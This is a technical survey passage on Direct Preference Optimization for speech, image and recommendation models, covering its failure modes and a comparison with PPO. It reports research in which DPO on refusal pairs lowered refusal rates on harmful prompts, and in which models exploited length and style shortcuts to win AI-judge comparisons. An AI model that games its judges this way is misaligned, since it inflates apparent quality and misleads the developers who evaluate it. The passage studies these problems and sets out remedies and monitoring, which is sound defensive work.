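Diffusion models produce an image or sound by gradually removing noise. They do not provide the token probabilities that standard DPO uses, so they need a different derivation, known as Diffusion-DPO.

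### Real speech against the model's own

*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a speech generator that represents each moment of speech with eight tokens. A language model reads the text and predicts the first of the eight. A second model fills in the other seven, using a three-second sample of the voice it should imitate. The second model learned from tokens of real speech, but in use it receives the first model's predictions, which differ systematically from real tokens.

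The researchers measured the effect by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a speech recogniser's transcript divided by the number of words in the text. The rate was 5.9% when the second model received tokens from real recordings and 7.2% when it received predicted tokens.

DPO was used to make the first model's tokens more realistic. For 50,000 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the chosen response was the tokens of the real recording and the rejected response was the model's own tokens for the same sentence. Training ran for three rounds in all, with fresh samples from the updated model in each later round. As a check on the labels, people listened to 100 of the pairs. They preferred the real tokens in 71% of them and the model's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest.

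The table gives the word error rate in percent and the voice's similarity to the sample, where 1 is a perfect match. The preference pairs contained no speakers from VCTK, the second test set.

| Training | LibriSpeech: errors | LibriSpeech: voice | VCTK: errors | VCTK: voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2 | 0.87 | 8.8 | 0.79 |
| More SFT on real tokens | 8.0 | 0.88 | 9.8 | 0.80 |
| Best of several samples | 8.0 | 0.88 | 7.5 | 0.79 |
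| PPO | 7.1 | 0.89 | 8.5 | 0.80 |
| DPO, round 1 | 6.7 | 0.88 | 8.5 | 0.82 |
| DPO, round 2 | 6.2 | 0.89 | 8.0 | 0.83 |
| DPO, round 3 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 7.9 | 0.83 |

More SFT on the same real tokens increased errors, so DPO's improvement must come from contrasting those tokens with the model's own output. The comparison with PPO is less clear because DPO had three rounds and PPO apparently only one, and after one round of DPO the two were level on VCTK. The paper's text gives the total fall in errors on LibriSpeech as 0.8 points, but the table shows 1.2.

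Human listeners also judged whether the DPO models or the starting model sounded more natural and closer to the voice sample, with six people rating each comparison. They preferred the DPO models, and the third round did better than the first.

DPO seems unable to reduce the error rate much further. The final rate of 6.0% is already close to the 5.9% that the second model reached with real tokens, although the two figures come from separate tests. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably come from the second model or the tokeniser, neither of which DPO trained. Using 250,000 pairs instead of 50,000 did not produce a larger gain.

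People did not rank any of the training pairs, so the "human preferences" in the paper's subtitle are indirect. Zhang and colleagues replaced "human feedback" with the more accurate "preference optimization" in the abstract of the conference version.

### Ranking speech by its meaning

Some models continue a spoken prompt using only speech tokens, with no intermediate text. They could serve languages that have no written form, but they commonly produce clearly pronounced speech that makes little sense, often repeating phrases or drifting off the subject. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the output of such models more meaningful.

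They started from TWIST, an open model with versions of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. Its tokeniser divides speech into 25 frames a second, assigns each frame to one of 500 clusters of similar sounds, and merges neighbouring frames from the same cluster. To build the pairs, the researchers

1. gave the model about three seconds of speech, cut at a word boundary, and sampled several continuations;
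2. converted each continuation to sound and transcribed it with Whisper, a speech recogniser;
3. had Mistral 7B, a text model, score the transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was as a continuation;
4. took a continuation that scored at least 3 as the chosen response and one that scored 1 as the rejected response. Very repetitive continuations could only be rejected ones.

In a second round, they raised the two thresholds to 4 and 2. They preferred DPO to online reinforcement learning because this chain of models is too slow to run on every new sample during training.

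They also tried ranking the transcripts by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The table compares the two rankings for the 1.3B model. In the StoryCloze tests, the model must give the right ending of a spoken story a higher probability than a wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%. The wrong ending is off-topic in the easier version and more plausible in the harder one.

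| TWIST 1.3B | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mistral score | GPT-4o score | StoryCloze, easier | StoryCloze, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 114.9 | 1.66 | 1.82 | 69.7 | 52.7 |
| More next-token training | 116.3 | 1.70 | 1.83 | 70.7 | 53.0 |
| DPO, ranked by perplexity | 52.1 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 67.7 | 52.6 |
| DPO, ranked by Mistral | 100.5 | 2.17 | 2.06 | 74.2 | 54.3 |

Training on outputs ranked by perplexity cut perplexity by more than half, but it barely changed the score GPT-4o gave the model and worsened its result on the easier StoryCloze test. The model had learned to produce predictable output rather than sensible output. Some translation models trained on BLEURT rankings had a similar problem. Training on Mistral's rankings worked better, and it also improved results on StoryCloze, which doesn't use an AI judge.

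The larger model improved more. With extra data and both rounds, the 7B version rose from 75.4% to 86.8% on the easier test (people score 90.2%) and from 55.1% to 61.1% on the harder one (people score 79.2%). Lin and colleagues report that human listeners also found the trained models' speech more meaningful. An automatic estimate of sound quality hardly changed for the 1.3B model (3.99 before and 3.98 after), as expected, because a judge ranked the pairs by transcript. The method ignores tone and emotion for the same reason.

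### Speech errors in the Qwen Omni models

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video, and answers in text and speech at once. One part, the Thinker, writes the text, and another, the Talker, predicts speech tokens from that text and the Thinker's internal representations. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker's first training data inevitably contained wrong transcripts and mispronunciations, so its speech sometimes included content that was not in the text.

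DPO is the second of the Talker's three training stages and targets these errors. For each text and voice sample, the developers ranked generated recordings by word error rate and by how often pauses failed to match the punctuation, then paired good recordings with bad ones. They tested the Talker on SEED, a test of speaking in an unfamiliar voice, immediately before and after this stage.

| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Chinese | English | Hard sentences |
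|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate before DPO | 1.70 | 2.72 | 7.97 |
| Word error rate after DPO | 1.42 | 2.33 | 6.54 |
| Voice similarity before DPO | 0.752 | 0.632 | 0.747 |
| Voice similarity after DPO | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.752 |

Errors fell by 14% to 18% without any loss of voice similarity. The absolute gains on ordinary sentences are small, but there was little room to improve, since recordings of real people score 1.25 in Chinese and 2.14 in English. A second table in the report gives the trained model's Chinese error rate as 1.30 instead of 1.42. The report does not include a run with more SFT on the good recordings, so the gains may not come entirely from contrasting good recordings with bad ones.

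Human listeners rated naturalness only after the third stage, which adapts the Talker to particular voices. Those versions scored between 4.51 and 4.62 in English, but the ratings do not show whether DPO made the speech more or less natural. Transcription accuracy does not show this either, because flat, careful speech can be easy for a recogniser to transcribe.

In Qwen3-Omni, DPO is the third of the Talker's four training stages. The developers built preference pairs from speech in various languages to make the Talker more stable and better at multilingual speech, but their description of the stage doesn't include measurements of its effect. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a further change, the use of preference pairs from human feedback.

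*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) later reported word error rates of 0.83, 0.93 and 5.22 on the same three SEED sets, but comparing these with the earlier scores does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the systems differ in many other ways.

### Other speech generators

Developers of smaller speech models also use DPO to reduce gross failures. The *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) targets recordings that stop too early or fail to stop. The developers generated 11 candidates for each of 5,089 training sentences in four languages and scored them for word errors and voice similarity. They then used the average log-probability per token in the DPO loss instead of the sum, because a runaway recording has far more tokens than a good one and could otherwise dominate the comparison.

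Averaging over tokens changes the role of β, which is set to 0.1. Even if training doubled the probability of every chosen token and halved that of every rejected one, the margin would be only 0.14 and the pair's weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.47. The pairs therefore keep nearly their initial weight throughout training. The same recogniser and voice model also scored the final system, so a listening test would be a useful check.

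*Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses DPO to make Qwen3-TTS more expressive, then applies GSPO to balance expressiveness against sound quality, correct words and a consistent voice. *AlignDPO* (2026) modifies the loss to reduce invented speech, but shows this on only one model, one tokeniser and one dataset.

Human ratings matter most where no metric captures the goal. The *AuK Technical Report* (2026) found that success in speech editing depends on naturalness and on how far an edit should go. It therefore used human ratings of 20 versions of each edit, discarding any group in which all 20 received the same rating. AuK generates sound by a process similar to diffusion, so its loss follows Diffusion-DPO.

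DPO can also damage speech. Step-Audio-AQAA answers with text and audio tokens in a single sequence. When its developers applied DPO to all the tokens, the speech no longer always matched the text. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) suggests that DPO had partly impaired the model's ability to produce voice tokens. The developers then left the audio tokens out of the loss, much as Mask-DPO leaves out some sentences.

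### Text answers about sound

Developers also apply DPO to audio-understanding models such as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which take audio as input and answer in text. The recording is part of the prompt, and both responses in each pair are text, so DPO can make the answers more accurate or helpful but does not teach the model to speak. Even a model that can speak may receive only this kind of training. *UniVerse* (2026), a project on music from under-represented cultures, switched off audio generation in Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni and ran DPO on their written answers.

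*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference pairs to train a model to write answers in a spoken rather than a written style, so that they suit being read aloud. The training changes the wording of the answers but not the voice.

### Ranking pictures in Emu3

Emu3 is an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text, images and video by predicting tokens. Before DPO, its developers fine-tuned it on high-quality images and raised the resolution from 512 to 720 pixels. The resulting model then generated eight to ten images for each of a set of user prompts. Three people scored every image for visual appeal and for how well it matched the prompt. The highest-scoring image for each prompt became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response.

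The developers kept the tokens that the model originally generated, because converting saved pictures back into tokens might have produced slightly different ones, and DPO would then have trained on sequences that the model never generated. They also added the ordinary next-token loss to the DPO loss.

Most automatic scores got worse.

| Test | Emu3 | Emu3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FID (distance from real photographs, lower is better) | 12.8 | 19.3 |
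| CLIP match with the prompt | 0.313 | 0.312 |
| GenEval (objects, colours, positions) | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GenEval, prompts expanded by GPT-4V | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.791 | 0.754 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.742 | 0.716 |
| DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 80.6 | 81.6 |

*Emu3* calls the decline slight and suggests that the preference pairs emphasised beauty, which the automatic tests do not measure. This reasonably explains why FID rose by half, since polished pictures look less like ordinary photographs. It is a less convincing explanation for GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which test whether a picture matches its prompt, because the human scores were supposed to cover that too.

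Another flaw in the comparison is that the developers tested Emu3 at 512 pixels and the DPO version at 720, so the change in resolution could account for some of the differences, whether gains or losses. The report states that DPO improved both visual quality and prompt following in a human evaluation, which used 100 prompts with three raters each. People seem to have preferred the DPO version's results, but they judged them by the same two criteria used to produce the training pairs.

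Emu3's performance is no longer competitive. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) lists it at 0.54 on GenEval, compared with 0.80 for Janus-Pro 7B, another model that generates images token by token. Emu3's successor produces text and images in any order, and *Emu3.5* (2025) attributes part of its ability to "large-scale reinforcement learning". That term more often means online training, but it could include DPO, since the Qwen2.5-Omni developers use it for their DPO stage. Emu3 remains the clearest documented case of DPO on image tokens among models that generate both text and images.

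### Human judges and automatic scores

The four main experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of DPO.

| Experiment | Tested before and after DPO | Compared with more training without rejected responses | Human judgement of the DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechAlign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Align-SLM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Yes | No | Only after a later stage |
| Emu3 | Yes, but at different resolutions | No | Yes |

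The two academic speech studies provide the strongest evidence, although their starting models were much weaker than current commercial systems. The Qwen result comes from a better model, and its measure is fairly direct, since a wrong word is an error regardless of the listener's taste. Naturalness is harder to measure automatically. *SpeechJudge* trained a model to judge it, which reached 77.2% accuracy on the project's own benchmark, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary reward model. Developers who use such a judge to label preference pairs can expect more than a fifth of the labels to be wrong.

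## How training fails and how to notice it

DPO can go wrong while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss depends only on the reward margins of the stored pairs. The loss does not measure how probable the chosen responses still are or what the model now writes. In the most common failures, the chosen responses lose probability, answers grow longer, quality peaks and then declines, or unimportant tokens dominate the update. Developers can log signs of each of these. Detecting hidden traits or style shortcuts in the data, or a vision model that ignores the image, requires the separate checks described earlier.

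### Likelihood displacement

Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and of the rejected response by 12. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 12) = 0.7 and the loss is about 0.403, the same as if the chosen response had gained 2 and the rejected one had lost 5. But the chosen response is now about 148 times less probable than under the reference model. Since probabilities sum to 1, responses outside the pair must have become more probable.

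In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen response, but the probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning. To show this as simply as possible, they trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to use a single token to agree or disagree with it. The table gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

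| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The harmful cases are those in which the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing.

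The reason lies in how a model scores the next token. It has a vector for every token and takes the inner product of that vector with its internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two have in common cancels. As a toy example, give each token one coordinate for negation and one for plainness, with No at (1, 0.5), Never at (1.5, −0.5) and Yes at (−1, 0.5). The step then points along (−0.5, 1). It changes the score of No by 0, that of Never by −1.25 and that of Yes by +1. Yes gains on No, although it appears in neither response. (The example ignores changes to the token vectors themselves.)

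For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score. If h_c and h_r are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = h_c · h_r − |h_c|²

A higher score should mean more displacement. This was tested by training three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Training on sets with higher scores always reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while training on the sets with the lowest scores increased it.

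In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues had instead attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where few words differ, such as two solutions that disagree on one digit. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback. This doesn't refute the earlier explanation, because UltraFeedback's responses mostly come from different models and few are likely to be near copies. In a near copy, training pushes the probability of the words after the difference up in one response and down in the other, and the model may barely distinguish the two contexts.

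The most worrying result is that DPO can make models refuse less when it is meant to make them refuse more. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, then marked refusals as better than answers that complied, using a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the chosen one, and harmful answers became more likely.

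The log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even while the model is improving. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from it. The average of log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which cannot be positive, so any change to the model tends to lower it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates rose at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and declined only past a certain point.

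A fall in a response's log-probability is also more serious when the response is short. A drop of 5 spread evenly over 100 tokens makes each token about 5% less probable, but the same drop over a five-token refusal makes each token about 63% less probable.

### Keeping the chosen response probable

The most common remedy is to add a likelihood term, the SFT loss on the chosen response, as researchers have done for translation, mathematics and images. Pang and colleagues average this term over tokens and give it a weight of 1. With β = 0.1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a margin of 0.7, DPO pulls the chosen log-probability up with a strength of 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.033 and pushes the rejected one down equally hard. The likelihood term adds 0.01 to the upward pull. At a margin of 3.5, DPO's own pull shrinks to 0.003, so the added term provides most of the upward pull. The term therefore matters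 most late in training, when DPO's pull on the chosen response is weak.

DPO-Positive, the method proposed in *Smaug*, applies a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. It replaces the margin in the loss with

margin − β · λ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_c|x)/π_θ(y_c|x)])

In the worked case, λ = 2 reduces the margin from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.1 × 2 × 5 = −0.3. The loss is then 0.854, higher than the 0.693 at the start of training, so these changes in probability no longer reduce the loss. A large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can still outweigh the penalty.

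Developers can also remove pairs whose responses are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than training on all the pairs with a likelihood term added to the loss, although the added term also prevented the drop. The refusal rate fell again when they kept more than 15% of the pairs. Most high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers. A developer who already has a judge's verdict on each response could therefore start by removing pairs with matching verdicts.

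Of these remedies, the likelihood term has the best record in later work. InternVL3.5 used it in 2025 at every model size, and a similar anchor reduced endless repetition in OPA-DPO. However, a similar term lowered results in *Building Math Agents*. Later work also supports the broader advice to use clearly different responses. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, got better results after they widened the gap within their judged pairs. But researchers have mostly tested each remedy against ordinary DPO and not against the other remedies, so the evidence does not show how the remedies rank.

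### Growth in response length

People and AI judges tend to prefer somewhat longer answers, and DPO can exaggerate this preference. Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect with Pythia 2.8B in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of its training data. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

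Training had produced a preference for length that was visible only in the model's own answers, where length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. A check on the stored pairs would have missed it, because implicit reward had little or no correlation with length there.

The growth was also fast. With β = 0.1, the dialogue model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at the same point. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO often seems to converge within a few hundred steps because the model quickly learns to write longer answers, which score higher with GPT-4 as the judge, and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

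Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and gives

L = −log σ( margin + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) )

The penalty has a plus sign because it works by lowering the loss for pairs whose chosen response is longer, and a pair with a low loss has little influence on the model. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

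In a two-epoch run on the dialogue data, the model with the penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO. Its answers were almost half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of ordinary DPO's. On the summaries, the penalty lowered win rates slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Another approach divides each response's log-probability by its length. Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and uses

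L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) log[π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Averaging the log-ratios over tokens gives a much smaller value than summing them, so β has to be much larger. Lambert and colleagues used β = 5 for Tülu 3, fifty times the usual default of 0.1.

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed, also removes the reference model and adds a target γ that the difference has to exceed:

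L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π_θ(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π_θ(y_r|x) − γ )

The SimPO paper argues that a model chooses words according to its own probabilities, not their ratio to a reference model's. After ordinary DPO, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. The paper recommends setting SimPO's β between 2 and 2.5 and its γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

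Meng and colleagues compared the losses on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the length-controlled win rate first and the uncorrected one second, both in percent. IPO is a loss with a fixed target for the margin.

| Training | Mistral 7B, own SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4 / 6.2 | 17.1 / 14.7 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 |
| DPO with length penalty | 17.4 / 12.8 | 27.3 / 24.5 |
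| IPO | 11.8 / 9.4 | 20.3 / 20.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 34.8 |

SimPO led clearly here, but it only matched DPO on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. Meng and colleagues also say that SimPO does not substantially lengthen answers, but this is true of only some of their models. For Mistral Instruct, the length correction lowers SimPO's score, which suggests that its answers were longer than the baseline's. The answers of their best model, built on Gemma 2 9B, grew by 17%. SimPO does not prevent displacement, because the difference between the two averages can widen while both fall, and without a reference model the loss doesn't measure how far they have moved from their starting values. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to its starting point.

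*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that length counts for less. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than those of existing methods, along with better results.

Length normalisation remains in use. In 2026, ZONOS3-Mini applied it to speech and PEA-DPO used the same kind of average for images. A length filter on the data, like the one used for Olmo 3 Instruct, is easier to inspect, but it can't remove other shortcuts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists style as well as length among the features that models exploit.

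### Over-optimisation

Even without a length problem, a model can train for too long or move too far from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three loss functions. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With low values of β, the 6.9B model usually peaked after a quarter of an epoch. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model and declined almost immediately.

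They describe the pattern with a formula that researchers had earlier fitted to RLHF. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

quality = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula fitted the win rates well, but so did an ordinary quadratic in d. The experiments therefore give good evidence of a peak and little evidence for this exact curve. A developer can't use the formula to predict the peak for a new model either, because a and b are unknown until several runs have passed it.

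One cause is that the preference pairs leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. The loss is lowest when y₁ and y₂ are equally probable. A model can achieve this by giving each 50%, or by giving both the same tiny probability and putting the rest on y₃, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets also cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and each further training step can move probability to responses that nobody has rated.

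The usual training metrics do not show where the win rate peaks. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and either the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same divergence on Anthropic's dialogue data, where accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving after the win rate had begun to fall. Holding out some pairs, the standard protection against overfitting, therefore does not protect against this failure.

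The simplest remedies are to raise β or stop training earlier, but no single setting of either works in every case. Zephyr's chat scores were still rising after three epochs, and translation models needed β = 0.7 to avoid repetition. In the Pythia 2.8B experiments, a length penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate, but the decline in win rate remained and may have become worse.

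IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared error, so a margin beyond the target raises the loss again. Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO stayed closer to the reference model and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or no decline at 6.9B parameters. However, it scored below DPO in both columns of the AlpacaEval table above, so its stability may come with some loss of quality compared with DPO when DPO training is stopped at the right time.

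Ultra-DPO adds training on fresh samples. The model writes new responses during training and scores them with its own implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. According to He and colleagues, it outperforms DPO, IPO, SimPO and several reinforcement learning algorithms. However, in experiments by Park and colleagues, the implicit reward was biased towards length on such samples. Fresh samples expose this bias, but a model that scores its own samples may also reinforce it.

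### Tokens that obscure the decision

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, although a few of them often decide which response is better. This is a problem in recommendation systems that generate an item's identifier token by token. The early tokens give a broad category, and the later ones narrow it down to a video or product. Li (2026) found in *Aligning Where It Matters* that the early tokens carry most of the information about what a user wants, and that the later ones interfere with learning them under DPO.

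The later tokens can inflate the margin. With β = 1, if they alone widen the gap between the two log-probabilities by 3, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even if the model still chooses the wrong category. Training on the later tokens can also change shared parameters in ways that make the choice of category worse. A larger total margin therefore does not guarantee a better choice of category.

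Li's method, critical-branch DPO, applies the loss only at the first position where the two identifiers differ. If p is the part they share, and t_c and t_r are the next tokens, the margin becomes

β log[π_θ(t_c|x,p)/π_ref(t_c|x,p)] − β log[π_θ(t_r|x,p)/π_ref(t_r|x,p)]

This resembles Step-DPO with a single token in place of a reasoning step. Li proves that the method increases the margin at this position and reports that it worked on two recommendation datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K. The guarantee does not cover the probability of the chosen token. "No" lost probability to "Yes" when training used a pair of single tokens, so a third category could still gain probability here while both tokens in the pair lose it.

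A different problem arises when both responses in a pair begin with the same tokens. These tokens cancel in the DPO loss, as in Step-DPO, so they get no update from that pair. Chen (2026), who also works on recommendation, argues instead that DPO penalises a shared first token because it appears in the rejected item. In Chen's training data, 34.6% of pairs share the first identifier token. *TAB-PO* (2026) describes the cancellation in models that extract structured data, where most of the output is brackets, field names and other text that does not affect correctness. It adds a term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is still unsure about, including those before the first difference.

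Other methods from 2026 address ordinary text, where no single position decides the outcome:

- *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token in the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, with low weights for tokens whose penalty would probably damage good behaviour.
- *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves a small set of very common tokens out of the margin, and reports consistent gains on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.
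- *Se-DPO* (2026) updates the importance of each token during training, because the set of important tokens changes considerably between the early and late stages.

The last finding is an argument against any fixed weighting, including a frequency mask. But a mask is much simpler, and the implicit reward that could supply changing weights sometimes overweights punctuation and line breaks. For a task with one identifiable decision, comparing only the tokens that express it seems safer. For open-ended text, developers have less reason to abandon the ordinary sum until someone compares these methods on the same data.

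### What to log

Most training software reports the loss, the margin and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. All three can look normal during every failure described above. More useful measurements track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, or use newly generated text.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen responses, in total and per token | Keeps falling, especially for short responses | Likelihood displacement |
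| Share of pairs in which a judge gives both responses the same verdict | High before training starts | Risk of displacement |
| Average length of new answers | Rises above that of the chosen responses | Length growth |
| Share of new answers that repeat or never finish | Rises from one checkpoint to the next | Displacement, or β too low |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises while the win rate is flat or falling | Over-optimisation |
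| Win rate against the reference model, corrected for length | Falls while accuracy on held-out pairs improves | Over-optimisation |
| Margin on the tokens that decide the answer | Stays flat while the total margin grows | Interference from other tokens |

The developer has to measure the KL divergence on responses sampled from the current model, not on the stored pairs. They can use the same samples to measure length, repetition and win rate, so one batch per checkpoint is enough for most of the entries in the table.

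The first checkpoints should come early. In the Pythia experiments, answers had nearly doubled in length after 10% of an epoch, and some models had passed their peak after 25%, so a developer who evaluates only at the end of each epoch would miss both changes. Evaluations also need enough prompts, because a small sample can hide a real decline or suggest a false one. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 3 points with 1,000.

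Safety training also requires measuring refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts at every checkpoint. The DPO loss was still improving when the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell by more than half, and only the model's answers showed that training was having the opposite of its intended effect.

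## DPO compared with online reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments described so far compare DPO with SFT or with the model it started from. Developers also have to decide whether DPO is enough or online reinforcement learning is worth the extra cost. Online training usually produces a better model if the reward is reliable and the run is well tuned. DPO costs much less, and repeatedly refreshing its preference pairs closes much of the gap in quality.

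### What online training costs

PPO needs extra models in memory, but the time spent generating responses can matter more. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites figures from one day of a Microsoft training run, in which the median attempt at a task took 2 minutes for instruction-following, 51 minutes for web research and 93 minutes for software engineering. DPO also uses such attempts to build its preference pairs, but a developer can generate them once, in parallel, and reuse them in every later run.

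*OffSeeker* (2026) takes this approach with research agents, which search for information over many steps. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones. This produced about 21,000 pairs, and training on them required no further searching.

Online training needs a reward model or AI judge when no program can check the answer, and that judge must stay accurate as the trained model's output changes. DPO only needs correct labels on its stored preference pairs. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on synthetic preference data.

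### A response that appears in no pair

Xu, Fu and colleagues make the best-known theoretical argument against DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They consider a model with three possible responses and a dataset with one pair, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂.

| Model | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible result of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
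| Result of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives y₁ a probability of a and y₂ a probability of b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest when b = 0, however small a is. The model in the second row therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it usually gives a response that nobody has rated. PPO cannot produce this model, because its optimum is found by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results, so a response with a reference probability of zero still has a probability of zero.

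Xu and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that every model PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some models that minimise it. The second part depends on the zero in the first row. Real language models give every response some probability, so any model that minimises the DPO loss is also the PPO optimum for some reward function that fits the data equally well. If the reference model gave y₃ a probability of 0.001 and the reward model scored it 0.84 higher than y₁, then with β = 0.1, PPO's optimum would also produce y₃ about nine times as often as y₁.

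PPO has a practical advantage over DPO because it samples from the current model. It can therefore correct a rise in the probability of a response that is missing from the preference data, which DPO never evaluates. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

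### Dialogue and programming contests

Xu and colleagues then compared the two methods on real tasks. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, only 55.4% of a Llama 2 7B model's responses were safe after ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, ranked by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. But PPO's responses were much more helpful, scoring +1.69 compared with −2.96 for four-round DPO, where zero is the level of an earlier public model.

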